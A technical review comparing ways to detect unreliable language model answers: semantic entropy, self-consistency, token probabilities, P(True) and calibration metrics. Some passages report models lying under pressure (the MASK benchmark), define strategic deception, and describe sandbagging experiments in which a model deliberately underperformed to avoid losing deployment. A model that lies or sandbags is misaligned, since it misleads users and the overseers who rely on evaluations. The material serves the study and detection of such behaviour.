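# Detecting unreliable language model answers: perturbation methods compared with sampling, confidence scores and judge models

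## What counts as an unreliable answer, and two ways to look for one

A large language model is a program that answers a question by continuing the text one fragment at a time, and its prose is equally fluent whether the answer is right or wrong. An answer is unreliable if nobody should act on it unchecked, because it may be wrong, made up, deliberately false, or deliberately below what the model can do. A detector of unreliable answers scores how suspect each answer is, so that a person or another program can check it, discard it or send the question elsewhere.

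Detectors fall into two main families. Output-based methods use only what the undisturbed model produces. Perturbation-based methods change the prompt or the model's internals and measure how the model's behaviour changes. Which family does better depends a good deal on what is wrong with the answer. The research literature is of limited help here because it uses the word "hallucination" for very different failures. Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, audited 91 papers with that word in their titles and found that only 35% defined it as a confident or plausible error.

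### From prompt to answer

A prompt is the text a model receives. The program that runs the model splits the prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a long list of numbers. A stack of layers then processes these lists. Each layer combines them with weights, which are numbers fixed during training, and passes the results to the next layer. These intermediate results are called activations. After the last layer, the model gives a probability for every token that could come next. The program picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the computation to get the next one.

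The probability of a whole answer is therefore a product. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, write it, for an answer $y$ of $T$ tokens to a prompt $x$, as

$$p(y \mid x) = p_1 \times p_2 \times \cdots \times p_T,$$

in which $p_t$ is the probability that the model gave to the token in place $t$, in view of the prompt and the tokens already written. Two tokens with probabilities 0.9 and 0.5 give an answer with probability 0.45. Long answers get small probabilities for this reason alone, and the usual correction is to take the $T$-th root.

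Temperature is a setting that sharpens or flattens the next-token probabilities before the program draws from them. Suppose one token has probability 0.6 and the only other candidate has 0.4. At temperature 0 the program always picks the first, which is called greedy decoding. At temperature 1 it picks the second four times in ten, and at 0.5 about three times in ten. So the same prompt and weights can produce different answers on different runs.

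### Four kinds of unreliable answer

The question "What is the target of sotorasib?" can serve as an example for all four. Sotorasib is a cancer drug, and the correct answer is KRAS G12C, a mutant protein.

The question comes from Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, who describe a model that sometimes answered G12C and sometimes G12D under identical instructions. They call such answers confabulations, meaning claims that are both wrong and arbitrary, in that they depend on irrelevant details such as the random seed. Wrong answers that vary like this are the easiest to detect, since asking again will often expose them.

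Now suppose that the model answers G12D every time. This is a consistent error, and asking again only repeats it. *Too Consistent to Detect* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) counts an error as consistent if the greedy answer is wrong and 15 further samples at temperature 0.5 all mean the same thing as that answer. Across Qwen and Llama models of 1 to 72 billion parameters, varying errors became much rarer as models grew, while the number of consistent errors stayed level or rose slightly. If that trend continues, consistent errors will make up a growing share of the remaining errors. However, consistency is a matter of degree, and the test applies a strict cutoff. A model that gives the same wrong answer 95% of the time will repeat it in all 15 samples in only about 46% of trials, so the same question can pass the test in one trial and fail it in another.

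Kim and colleagues use "confabulation" in nearly the opposite sense from Farquhar and colleagues. They ask the model each failed question again in up to 30 paraphrases, with several instructions and decoding settings. If any variant produces the right answer, they call the error a semantic illusion. If none does, and the model never admits uncertainty, they call it a confabulation. The sotorasib answer that flips between G12C and G12D is therefore a confabulation for Farquhar and colleagues and a semantic illusion for Kim and colleagues. Kim and colleagues' confabulations also differ from consistent errors, because a model may repeat G12D under one wording of the question and answer correctly under another. Rewording methods can detect a consistent error when this happens.

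Kim and colleagues also set aside answers such as "I don't know", which already warn the reader. They re-evaluated 14 published methods on two models and found that the detectors among them flagged these admissions more often than confident errors. Some of the detectors' reported success may therefore come from flagging answers that readers least needed help to spot.

A deliberate falsehood has a different origin. Suppose the model answers G12C to a plain question but G12D when instructed to promote a rival drug. In *The MASK Benchmark*, Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) define lying as making a statement that differs from the speaker's belief, with the intent that the listener accept it. To test for a belief, they ask the model the same thing three times without pressure, add two indirect questions if the matter is yes-or-no, and count a belief only if the answers agree. They then compare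 that belief with what the model states under a prompt that rewards lying. Evasions do not count as lies. The weakest part of the method is that they build intent into the scenarios and do not check it case by case.

The lie rates listed for models from early 2025 and before ranged from 26.6% of examples for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 63% for Grok 2. Those rates are now out of date. A finding of more lasting interest is that, across 27 models, factual accuracy rose with training compute (rank correlation 0.87) while honesty fell (−0.60).

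The text of a single answer isn't enough to tell which of these has happened. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Hallucination to Scheming*, give the hypothetical example of a model that tells a user a supplement has strong clinical evidence behind it. The model may lack the facts, it may have learned in training that agreeing with users is rewarded, or it may be making the false claim to serve an objective, such as keeping the user engaged. They call only the last of these strategic deception. To establish it, they require evidence that the model has an objective, that it represents misleading the listener as a way to advance that objective, and that it chose its output on that basis, but few detectors provide anything like this.

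Finally, sandbagging misrepresents the model's ability. *Below-Chance Blindness* (2026) defines it as deliberate suppression of demonstrated capability on evaluations. For example, a model might answer G12D to the sotorasib question to keep down its score on a test of drug knowledge. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), a paper sceptical of much research on scheming by AI systems, describes two experiments. In one, researchers told a model to answer wrongly wherever a right answer might give dangerous information. In the other, they told a model that it would not be deployed if it got more than half its answers right; its score fell, and it wrote in its reasoning that it needed to underperform. The prompt supplied the motive in both cases, so the experiments show that models can sandbag but are weaker evidence of how often they would do so without such a prompt.

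A score well below chance can reveal sandbagging on its own. On 100 questions with four options each, blind guessing yields about 25 right answers, with a standard deviation of about 4. A score of 10 is too low to be explained by guessing, so the model must have used its knowledge of the right answers to avoid them. Clinicians have long applied this reasoning to patients who feign memory loss. The test can easily miss sandbagging in language models. When told to underperform, the small models tested in *Below-Chance Blindness* shifted towards particular answer positions instead of avoiding the right answers.

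### The two families, and the cases in between

An output-based method may use the model's answers, its token probabilities, its verbalised confidence (a probability or phrase in the output that expresses confidence in the answer) or the verdict of a judge model (a language model prompted to assess the answer). A perturbation-based method changes the prompt, activations, layers or weights and compares the model's behaviour with and without the change, or across several changes.

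Sampling ten answers at a nonzero temperature is output-based, because it varies which tokens are drawn without disturbing the computation that produces their probabilities. Two runs do diverge once they have drawn different tokens, since each drawn token becomes input for the next step, but everything in either run is still the model's own undisturbed output. Rewording the question between runs is perturbation-based, because the model then receives something the user did not write. Wang and Zhang (2026), in *A Systematic Evaluation of Black-Box Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Large Language Models*, call both "sampling-based" because both compare several responses, but they too separate direct sampling from sampling under perturbation.

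Asking a follow-up question such as "How sure are you?" adds to the prompt but doesn't count as perturbation, because the model has already answered and is only reporting on that answer. A method that injects noise and also samples at a temperature is perturbation-based, since the noise changes something inside the model.

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to predict from a model's activations whether the model's answer is right. Probes fall outside both families because they need more than the output but don't disturb the model. They are still useful to compare with perturbation, because anyone who can alter activations can usually read them too.

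### Where the uncertainty comes from, and who can see it

Many detectors in both families measure uncertainty, which has two sources. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from the question, because it is ambiguous or has several good answers. *Uncertainty Quantification and Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives the example "What is the capital of this country?", which no amount of knowledge could answer. Epistemic uncertainty comes from gaps in the model's knowledge, and more training or a search of outside documents can reduce it. Ten different answers to a request for a cat's name are therefore no problem, but ten different answers about the target of the drug sotorasib suggest that the model is unreliable on that question.

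Noise injection, which adds random numbers to the activations or weights while the model runs, is appealing partly because of this distinction. Liu, Pourreza and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Hallucination Detection through Noise Injection*, argue that temperature sampling captures mainly aleatoric uncertainty and that disturbing the activations captures the epistemic kind. On school mathematics problems, with a model of 7 billion parameters, the spread of answers under temperature alone and under noise alone correlated at 0.58, so the two measures overlap only partly. But each of those problems has one right number, which leaves little room for ambiguity, so most of the spread under temperature must also have come from the model's own weakness. The two labels seem to describe where the randomness enters better than they describe why the answers disagree. Neither kind of uncertainty covers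 every type of unreliable answer. A model that repeats the same error out of ignorance need not show any uncertainty, and a model that lies or sandbags may have no doubt about the right answer.

Black-box access to a model means seeing only the text it returns, while white-box access means being able to read and alter its internals. Wang and Zhang point out that many commercial models come through interfaces that give only black-box access. Token probabilities fall between the two because they are internal information that some providers return with the text. Providers also change what they return. GPT-4's token probabilities were not available when Farquhar and colleagues ran their experiments, but they were by the time their paper appeared.

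### Scoring the detector: AUROC and calibration

Most comparisons of detectors report a number called AUROC, short for area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It is the probability that the detector scores a random bad answer as more suspect than a random good one. A detector that ranks at random gets 0.5 and a perfect one gets 1.0. *Prefix-Safe Bayesian Belief Tracking for LLM Reasoning Reliability* (2026) writes it as a count over pairs. With $W$ for the wrong answers, $R$ for the right ones and $s$ for the suspicion score, the count is

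$$\text{AUROC} = \frac{1}{|W|\,|R|} \sum_{i \in W} \sum_{j \in R} \left[ \mathbf{1}\{s_i > s_j\} + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbf{1}\{s_i = s_j\} \right].$$

For example, three wrong answers might have scores of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and three right answers scores of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.1. Each of the nine pairs of one wrong and one right answer counts as 1 if the wrong answer has the higher score, ½ if they tie and 0 otherwise.

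| | Right, 0.6 | Right, 0.2 | Right, 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong, 0.9 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Wrong, 0.6 | ½ | 1 | 1 |
| Wrong, 0.4 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The cells add up to 7.5, and 7.5 divided by 9 is 0.83.

This depends only on the order of the scores. Calibration is how closely stated confidence agrees with the observed rate of correct answers. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense give the example of a model that always states a confidence of 0.7 and is right 70% of the time. The model is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help identify which answers are wrong.

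The table compares three detectors on the six answers above and shows that a detector can do much better on one of the two properties than on the other. Each score is treated as the stated risk that the answer is wrong. The last column gives the Brier score, which is the average squared gap between the stated risk and the outcome (1 for wrong, 0 for right), so lower is better.

| Detector | AUROC | Average stated risk (true rate 50%) | Brier score |
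|---|---|---|---|
| Scores as above | 0.83 | 47% | 0.16 |
| The same scores divided by ten | 0.83 | 5% | 0.44 |
| 0.5 for every answer | 0.50 | 50% | 0.25 |

Dividing the scores by ten doesn't change the order within any pair, so the AUROC stays the same. But a user who took the new scores at face value would expect an error rate of one in twenty when the actual rate is one in two. The constant detector is calibrated but useless for sorting answers. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) makes the same point about probes, which can be well calibrated but poor at separating right answers from wrong ones, or good at separating them but poorly calibrated.

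The most common measure of calibration, the expected calibration error, sorts answers into bins by stated confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy, weighting each bin by its size. The result depends on the choice of bins. For the first detector in the table, it is 0.03 with one bin and 0.20 with ten. Six answers are far too few to measure calibration, but the choice of bins also affects the result in larger samples.

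AUROC is still useful for comparing detectors whose scores have no common scale. *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* (Del, Kängsepp and colleagues, 2026) uses it for this reason. The numbers models give for verbalised confidence are often inaccurate, and self-consistency, the share of repeated answers that agree, moves in coarse steps that depend on the number of samples. Anyone who wants to act on the score itself has to check calibration separately, because developers are unlikely to have done so. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense looked through the public reports on nine recent model families, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and found no calibration results. AUROC also doesn't show how many alarms will be false, which depends on how common errors are and where the user sets the threshold.

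### What to ask of each method

Access to the model is the first consideration because it can rule out some methods. Someone who rents a model through a text interface can't use a detector that alters activations, however well it performs on open models.

The methods also differ in how many extra answers, extra models and labelled examples they need. Drawing ten samples takes roughly ten times as much generation as drawing one. Del and colleagues allowed reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer, up to 60,000 tokens for a single sample, so even a second sample takes substantial computation. A probe takes little computation to run but needs answers that somebody has already marked right or wrong.

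A method may detect some of the four targets and miss others, and an average over mixed errors hides this. Tan and colleagues tested semantic entropy, which measures how much sampled answers differ in meaning, on four models of 7 to 14 billion parameters. Its AUROC was between 0.82 and 0.92 on varying errors but between 0.36 and 0.54 on consistent ones, which is about chance or worse.

Which result signals trouble depends on what the detector is looking for. If it is looking for mistakes, the warning sign is instability, because an answer that changes under a small disturbance probably rests on little knowledge. If it is looking for deliberate falsehoods, the warning sign is a gap between what the model states under pressure and what it states when asked neutrally, even though each answer may be stable. If it is looking for sandbagging, the warning sign is a test score that rises when noise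 is added. Noise should make a model do worse, but *Below-Chance Blindness* cites earlier work in which injected noise recovered hidden ability.

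## Sampling several answers and measuring agreement

The most direct test of stability is to ask the same question again. A program sends one prompt to the model k times at a temperature above zero, compares the meanings of the k answers and turns the amount of disagreement into a score. This approach needs only the text of the answers, so black-box access is enough, and nobody has to label answers as right or wrong beforehand. Wang and Zhang note that the answer shown to the user often comes from a separate run at low temperature, in which case the samples are used only to estimate how far to trust it. The methods differ mainly in how they determine whether two answers agree.

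### From repeated answers to a score

Self-consistency began as a way to get better answers. The program samples several worked solutions to a problem, takes the final answer from each and returns the most common one. *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong* (Zhang, Gondara and Novikova, 2026) summarises the reasoning that a hard problem has several routes to its one right answer, while mistakes tend to lead to different answers. The share of samples that give the most common answer can then serve as a confidence score. For example, if five samples give 42, 42, 42, 40 and 36, the self-consistency is 0.6.

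Exact matching is enough for numbers and option letters, but not for free text, where two sentences can mean the same thing in different words. SelfCheckGPT (Manakul et al., 2023) handles free text by measuring how well the other samples support each sentence of the main answer. Different versions measure support by word overlap, by similarity of meaning, or by asking a language model whether the sample supports the sentence. An invented date in a biography should get little support, because other samples will probably give different dates.

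Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar proposed semantic entropy in 2023, and Farquhar and colleagues developed it in a 2024 *Nature* study. The method groups whole answers by meaning and measures the spread over the groups. *Semantic Entropy Probes* (2024) gives ten as the typical number of samples per question. Two answers belong together if each entails the other, meaning that each must be true whenever the other is. A small language model trained for this task labels whether one answer entails the other, contradicts it or does neither. The program takes the samples in order and puts each into the first group it matches, or into a new group if it matches none.

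Li, Dai and Li (2026), in *Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning for Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection*, write the resulting score as

$$SE = -\sum_j p(C_j)\,\log_2 p(C_j),$$

where $p(C_j)$ is the share of samples in group $C_j$. With logarithms to base 2, the unit is the bit. Suppose that five samples on the target of sotorasib split 3, 1, 1: three name KRAS G12C in various wordings, one names KRAS G12D and one names a different protein. The shares are 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, and the entropy is 0.44 + 0.46 + 0.46, or 1.37 bits after rounding. Five answers with five different meanings would give the maximum, 2.32 bits. Five samples that all say G12D give 0 bits, exactly the score of five samples that all give the right answer.

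Entropy takes more of the split into account than self-consistency does. A 3, 2 split and a 3, 1, 1 split both have a self-consistency of 0.6, but their entropies are 0.97 and 1.37 bits. However, entropy describes the question as a whole, so a user who receives one of the two minority answers in the 3, 1, 1 split sees the same 1.37 bits as a user who receives the majority answer. Another version of entropy weights each group by the probabilities the model gave to the answers in it, but the version used here only counts answers, so it works without token probabilities.

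### How well the scores find errors

Semantic entropy has become a standard baseline, so later studies have tested it independently. In *Beyond Semantic Equivalence*, Dong, Liu and colleagues (2026) ran it on Falcon-7B-instruct, an older open model. The AUROC was 0.82 on TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, but only 0.67 to 0.68 on three other question sets. SelfCheckGPT did worse than semantic entropy when Li, Dai and Li tested both on three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Its two listed versions reached at most 0.69 on TriviaQA, compared with 0.73 to 0.78 for semantic entropy.

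*Clustered Self-Assessment* (Cao, Kojima and colleagues, 2026) found that sampling did not always beat the probability of the single greedy answer, which needs no extra samples. On TriviaQA, across seven open models of 7 to 32 billion parameters, semantic entropy with eight samples had an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.85, compared with 0.88 to 0.90 for the greedy answer's probability. On Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, semantic entropy with four samples beat that probability on five of the seven models. At least four of the seven were base models without chat training, and raw probabilities may be more informative in such models. Even so, the TriviaQA result is a reason to check that sampling improves on token probabilities, where they are available, before using it.

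### Longer answers, and answers that differ in detail

Semantic entropy treats agreement as all or nothing, so it works badly for longer answers. Two paragraphs about the same drug rarely entail each other in both directions, because each usually contains some detail the other lacks. Every sample then forms its own group, and the entropy reaches its maximum whether the paragraphs nearly agree or contradict each other.

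One remedy is to measure how similar each pair of answers is instead of sorting the answers into groups. In the common scheme, which Wang and Zhang describe, an auxiliary model rates the similarity of every pair among k answers, and the score summarises the resulting k-by-k table. One minus the average similarity is a simple summary. The 2025 paper *Beyond Semantic Entropy* proposes a more elaborate one, semantic nearest neighbour entropy. In tests by Cao and colleagues, a simple pairwise score beat semantic entropy on TriviaQA, by 0.90 to 0.85 on Gemma 3 12B and by 0.84 to 0.82 on Qwen2.5 14B. But TriviaQA answers are only a few words long, so these gains are weak evidence about how the two scores compare on paragraphs.

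Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic Volume*, take a geometric route. An embedding model turns each answer into a list of numbers, which one can picture as an arrow of length 1, and answers with similar meanings point in similar directions. The score is the logarithm of the squared volume of the box that the arrows span:

$$\log \det\left(V^{\top}V + \epsilon I\right),$$

where the columns of $V$ are the arrows, after a step that reduces the number of dimensions, and $\epsilon$ is a tiny number that keeps the determinant above zero when two answers are identical. For two arrows, the squared volume is the squared sine of the angle between them: 0.03 at 10 degrees and 1 at a right angle. The method reads no token probabilities, though it used 100 labelled examples to set its alarm threshold. The paper reports better detection than semantic entropy on TriviaQA and on SQuAD, a reading-comprehension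 set, and it says outright that confident hallucinations are beyond its scope.

Dong and colleagues address a different fault in the grouping, which is that semantic entropy counts a difference in detail as a disagreement. It puts "KRAS G12C" and "KRAS" in different groups because the first entails the second but not the reverse. Their method, Logical Graph Uncertainty, uses these one-way entailments, which semantic entropy doesn't use. It starts from the same groups and finds the most specific ones, which no other group entails. To the share of each of these, it adds the shares of all the vaguer groups that it entails. It then rescales the totals to add up to 1, computes their entropy, and multiplies it by one plus the proportion of pairs among the most specific groups that contradict each other.

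Two sets of five answers, both split 3, 1, 1, show the effect. In the first set, three answers say "KRAS G12C", one says "a mutant form of KRAS" and one says "KRAS". "KRAS G12C" entails both of the other answers, so all five count towards it and the score is 0. In the second set, three answers say "KRAS G12C", one says "KRAS G12D" and one says "KRAS". The "KRAS" answer counts towards both specific answers, which gives them 0.8 and 0.4, or two thirds and one third after rescaling. The entropy is 0.92 bits, which doubles to 1.84 because the two specific answers contradict each other. Semantic entropy is 1.37 bits for both sets.

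On Falcon-7B-instruct, this raised the AUROC from 0.68 to 0.75 on Natural Questions, the largest of the four gains, and from 0.82 to 0.85 on TriviaQA. The lead over kernel language entropy, an earlier pairwise method, was at most 0.02, well within the error margins of about 0.05. Because the rule favors the most specific answer, it can also favor an invented detail. If four samples are "KRAS" and a fifth adds a made-up "G12D", the fifth gets all the support and the uncertainty score is 0, whereas semantic entropy would be 0.72 bits.

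Clustered Self-Assessment, a method from Cao and colleagues, turns the samples into a multiple-choice question. It groups the greedy answer and the extra samples by meaning, lists one answer from each group as an option, adds "None of the above", and asks the same model the question. The confidence score is the probability the model assigns to the option letter of the greedy answer. On TriviaQA, the method had an AUROC of 0.92 to 0.94 with eight extra samples and 0.92 to 0.93 with only two, while semantic entropy with two samples had 0.75 to 0.84.

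Much of the method's performance seems to come from the rival options. When Cao and colleagues removed the samples and asked the model about its own answer alone, the AUROC dropped to between 0.74 and 0.89. When they kept the samples but didn't group them, so that rewordings of one answer were listed as separate options, it was 0.87 to 0.91. The method needs token probabilities, which rules out many commercial models. It also loses most of the benefit of rival options when all the samples repeat one answer, because the only options left are that answer and "None of the above".

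### Choosing the number of samples, the temperature and the comparison model

Larger sets of samples are more likely to include an answer that the model rarely gives. If a model gives one wrong answer with probability 0.9 and the right one with probability 0.1, five samples will all repeat the wrong answer in 59% of trials, ten in 35% and twenty in 12%. Small samples also give coarse scores, since two answers can only agree or disagree, while five can split in seven ways. Most of the benefit comes from the early samples. For Qwen2.5 32B on TriviaQA, the semantic entropy results of Cao and colleagues rose from 0.76 with two samples to 0.83 with four and 0.84 with eight.

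Temperature changes the same odds. If the two answers in the example are single tokens and 0.9 is the probability at temperature 1, then at 0.5 it becomes 0.988, and ten samples all repeat the wrong answer in 88% of trials instead of 35%. *HACK* (2025) found this pattern in Mistral models, where more hallucinations looked certain at temperature 0.5 than at 1. At a high temperature, answers that the model reliably gets right start to vary too, which increases false alarms. The best setting therefore lies in between, though the choice hardly mattered for Clustered Self-Assessment on TriviaQA, where the AUROC moved by about 0.01 at most between temperatures of 0.25 and 1. On Natural Questions the difference reached 0.02 for one model, and the higher temperature was worse. Semantic entropy is probably more sensitive to temperature, because it has no second source of information when the samples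 all agree.

The comparison model can hide a real disagreement by merging different answers, such as G12C and G12D, or create a false one by separating two wordings of the same answer. Embedding models seem especially prone to merging different names or numbers, where a single character can change the meaning. Cao and colleagues found that entailment grouped answers better than embeddings in most configurations, and that methods forcing answers into a fixed number of groups did worst. Using a larger entailment model changed the AUROC by at most 0.007.

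Entailment models also sometimes label answers inconsistently. Dong and colleagues tested two rules that the labels should follow. If A entails B and B entails C, A should entail C, which held in 97.0% of cases. If A contradicts B, B should contradict A, which held in 92.8%. The program usually compares a new answer with only one representative of each group, so these inconsistencies can make the groups depend on the order of the samples. Cao and colleagues use a looser rule that also merges two answers if neither contradicts the other. This keeps "KRAS" and "KRAS G12C" together, but it might also merge answers that address different things.

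### Harmless variety and mixed answers

Li, Yu and colleagues give the example "Who played Spiderman?" Several actors have, so five samples may name three different people and all be right. This is aleatoric uncertainty, but semantic entropy counts it like any other disagreement. Logical Graph Uncertainty helps only if the answers differ in how detailed they are, not if they are separate and equally good. An entailment model that treats "Tobey Maguire" and "Tom Holland" as contradictory will make the score worse. Sampling alone can't show whether the answers differ because the question has several right answers or because the model knows little, so someone has to decide beforehand whether the question has a single right answer.

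Long answers are harder to score because one paragraph may contain nine true claims and a false one. A single score for the paragraph can't show which claim is false, and may not reflect the error at all if the true claims dominate. Dong and colleagues, who test only short answers, point to methods for long text that split an answer into claims and check each claim against the other samples. Checking ten claims against ten samples takes a hundred entailment checks. Long answers also create an ambiguity that short ones don't, because another sample may omit a claim without disputing it. A true but obscure detail may appear in only one sample out of ten, and a method that counts omission as disagreement will flag it.

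### Why some errors never vary

These methods miss consistent errors because sampling only shows how the model spreads its probability over possible answers. If training has put nearly all of that probability on a wrong answer, drawing more samples will mostly repeat that answer.

Common misconceptions are one likely source of repeated wrong answers, because models learn them from the text they train on. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) measured semantic entropy with five samples on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that people often get wrong, and found an AUROC of 0.58. Wrong answers varied slightly more than right ones, with a mean entropy of 0.115 against 0.060, but the two distributions overlapped too much to be useful. In multiple-choice tests, a preference for certain option positions can also make a model repeat an answer. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, shuffled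 the options and found that position accounted for part of the agreement. Ding also suggests that training on human preferences concentrates probability on one answer without making that answer more accurate, but does not test this.

Semantic entropy did worse than chance in some of the tests by Tan and colleagues because it ranked some correct answers as more suspect than consistent errors. It treats variation between answers as a sign of error, but consistent errors have entropy at or near zero by definition, while some correct answers vary.

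A model's sampled answers are often wrong even when they all agree. *Semantic Energy* (2025) reports results for Qwen3-8B only on questions where all the samples were grouped as having the same meaning. Its figures imply that the shared answer was wrong for 25% of these questions in TriviaQA and 44% in CSQA. Semantic entropy is zero for every such question, so it can't separate right answers from wrong ones, and its AUROC is 0.5. The paper's own score, which uses the model's token scores before they are converted to probabilities, reached an AUROC of 0.62 on TriviaQA and 0.67 on CSQA.

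### How many errors are consistent

Published estimates of how often wrong answers are consistent vary widely, partly because studies test consistency differently. Li, Dai and Li sampled ten answers per question from Llama 3 8B on SQuAD and found that about 12% of its hallucinations were identical in all ten samples. Ding used 50 samples per question on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions with four options. GPT-4.1 reached at least 80% agreement on 77% of the entries, and 48% of these answers were wrong. Since the model was wrong on 52% of all entries, about 71% of its errors met the 80% agreement threshold. The same calculation for the smaller GPT-4.1-mini gives about 46%, although its accuracy was slightly higher.

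Ding's samples came from 53 participants in a graduate course who wrote their own prompts, and nobody recorded the exact model versions. In a smaller rerun with fixed versions and one fixed prompt, the larger model again showed higher agreement but no gain in accuracy.

Zhang and colleagues tested newer models, GPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, on financial exam questions and on calculations from financial tables. They compared the answer to each original question with the answers to three variants and scored consistency from 0 to 1. Of 2,014 wrong answers, 60% scored 0.8 or more.

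| Source | Models and questions | Test of consistency | Share of errors that pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li, Dai and Li | Llama 3 8B, reading comprehension | Identical in 10 samples | about 12% |
| Ding | GPT-4.1-mini, science, four options | At least 80% of 50 samples agree | about 46% |
| Ding | GPT-4.1, science, four options | At least 80% of 50 samples agree | about 71% |
| Zhang and colleagues | GPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, finance | Consistency of 0.8 or more over 4 versions | 60% |

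The last figure reflects more than resampling, because most of the variants altered the prompt, for instance by rewording the question or reordering the options. Such changes should change answers more often than resampling does. But with only three variants, there are few chances to see a disagreement, and each question is counted up to ten times, once for each type of variation. Four-option questions also raise agreement because there are few wrong answers to choose from. So 60% isn't a general rate, but it is evidence that consistent errors are not just a weakness of small, old models.

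*AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026), which tested models on the American law school admission exam, calls the errors of frontier models deterministic, but its results only partly support this. On 1,037 questions, GPT-5 was right 97.3% of the time with one sample, which leaves about 28 errors. A majority vote over five samples corrected 18 of them, so most of the errors varied between samples, and only those that remained after the vote were consistent.

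Agreement still helps distinguish correct answers from wrong ones in the financial data. According to Zhang and colleagues' counts, a filter that accepts answers with a consistency of at least 0.8 lets through 90% of all answers. Of the accepted answers, 5.8% are wrong, compared with 34% of the rejected ones. The filter reduces the error rate by a third compared with no filter, but it still accepts most of the wrong answers. A stricter threshold barely helps, because consistent wrong answers make up 5.2% of all observations at a threshold of 0.8 and 5.1% at perfect agreement.

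### What can be done about consistent errors

A second model may disagree with an answer that the first model keeps repeating. Tan and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same mistake on just 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5 14B made a consistent error. The financial data are less encouraging. GPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 shared 159 consistent wrong answers, whereas Zhang and colleagues would have expected about 45 shared errors of any kind if the two models failed independently. The two results come from different models and question types, so neither gives a rate that can be applied to a new task, but a second model's errors clearly aren't independent of the first's.

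Those who can retrain the model can also fine-tune it to make semantic entropy more effective. Li, Dai and Li fine-tuned three models on several different wordings of each correct answer to encourage more varied output. The answers varied in meaning mainly when the model was hallucinating, which helped semantic entropy detect more errors. On SQuAD, the AUROC for Llama 3 8B rose from 0.71 to as much as 0.76, compared with 0.72 after ordinary fine-tuning on single answers. On Natural Questions, ordinary fine-tuning alone achieved nearly the whole gain, raising the AUROC from 0.68 to 0.75, so the benefit of the varied wordings depends on the data.

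The remaining option that doesn't require retraining is to perturb the model, either by rewording the prompt or by adding noise during sampling. Kim and colleagues found that measures based on meaning suit errors that some rewording can correct, while signals from inside the model were more informative for errors that persist under every rewording.

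## Confidence scores from a single answer

Scoring a single answer takes much less compute than sampling. It may also detect some consistent errors, since a model can give the same wrong answer on every run and still assign it a lower probability than it assigns to its right answers. Three such scores need no training: the probability of the answer's tokens, the probability the model assigns to the claim that its answer is true, and verbalised confidence. Probes need training, but they can use the activations from the run that produced the answer.

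### Token probability and entropy

Zhou, Medina and Chawla (2026), in *Can LLMs Detect Their Confabulations?*, use the average logarithm of the token probabilities as their simplest score:

$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p_t.$$

This is the logarithm of the $T$-th root of the answer's probability, the usual correction for length. Scores closer to 0 mean higher confidence.

Token entropy also takes account of the tokens the model could have written instead. At place $t$ it is

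$$H_t = -\sum_v p_t(v)\,\log_2 p_t(v),$$

where $v$ runs over all possible tokens. If one token has probability 0.98 and another 0.02, the entropy is 0.14 bits; if both have 0.5, it is 1 bit. A program can average these values over the answer or take the highest. Both scores describe the undisturbed computation, unlike the causal robustness margin, which is the smallest push on the activations that changes the meaning of the answer.

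Neither score distinguishes doubt about a fact from doubt about wording. Suppose one model writes "KRAS G12C" as two tokens. It gives "KRAS" a probability of 0.5, because "The" and "Sotorasib" are also good ways to begin, and then gives "G12C" 0.98. A second model gives "KRAS" 0.98 but then splits its probability evenly between "G12C" and "G12D". Both answers have an average log probability of −0.36 (natural log), but only the second model is unsure which mutation the drug targets.

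Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, also point out that the probability of one correct answer is split between wordings such as "Washington" and "George Washington, the first US president". They avoid this problem by using multiple-choice questions in which the model sees every option and replies with a letter, so that each answer is a single token. In this format, their largest models, with up to 52 billion parameters, were well calibrated on a wide range of questions. This method does not work for free-text answers. Semantic entropy groups their different wordings, but it needs several samples.

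LogTokU uses the model's raw scores from before they are converted to probabilities. The conversion keeps only the differences between scores, so raw scores of 2 and 1 give the same probabilities as 12 and 11. LogTokU treats higher raw scores as stronger evidence and averages over the ten least reliable tokens. In tests by Zhou and colleagues, it beat the average log-probability in only two of nine comparisons.

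### Asking the model whether its answer is true

P(True), which Kadavath and colleagues introduced, measures a model's confidence in its answer through a choice between two tokens. After the model answers, it receives a second prompt containing the question and its answer. In the version that Zhou and colleagues use, the prompt continues with "Is the proposed answer: (1) True (0) False" and ends with "The proposed answer is:". The score is the probability that the model gives to "1" as the next token. This takes one extra pass over a short text, and different wordings of the same answer should get similar scores.

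Kadavath and colleagues tested P(True) on general knowledge, arithmetic, story completion and code. It separated right answers from wrong ones, and most measures improved with model size. Solved examples in the prompt improved calibration more than AUROC. The models tended to overrate the plausibility of their own answers. They assessed an answer better after seeing several of their other samples, but this version of the method needs more than one answer. Cao and colleagues likewise found that a model assesses its answer better when it sees alternatives.

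P(True) gives weaker results on smaller models. Zhou and colleagues tested Fanar 9B, Qwen2.5 7B and Gemma 3 12B on three question sets, and P(True) did worse than the average log-probability in six of the nine comparisons. On TriviaQA, its AUROC was 0.63 to 0.74, compared with 0.77 to 0.81 for the average log-probability. Their prompt contained no solved examples, but these mainly affect calibration, so model size seems a likelier reason that P(True) ranked answers poorly.

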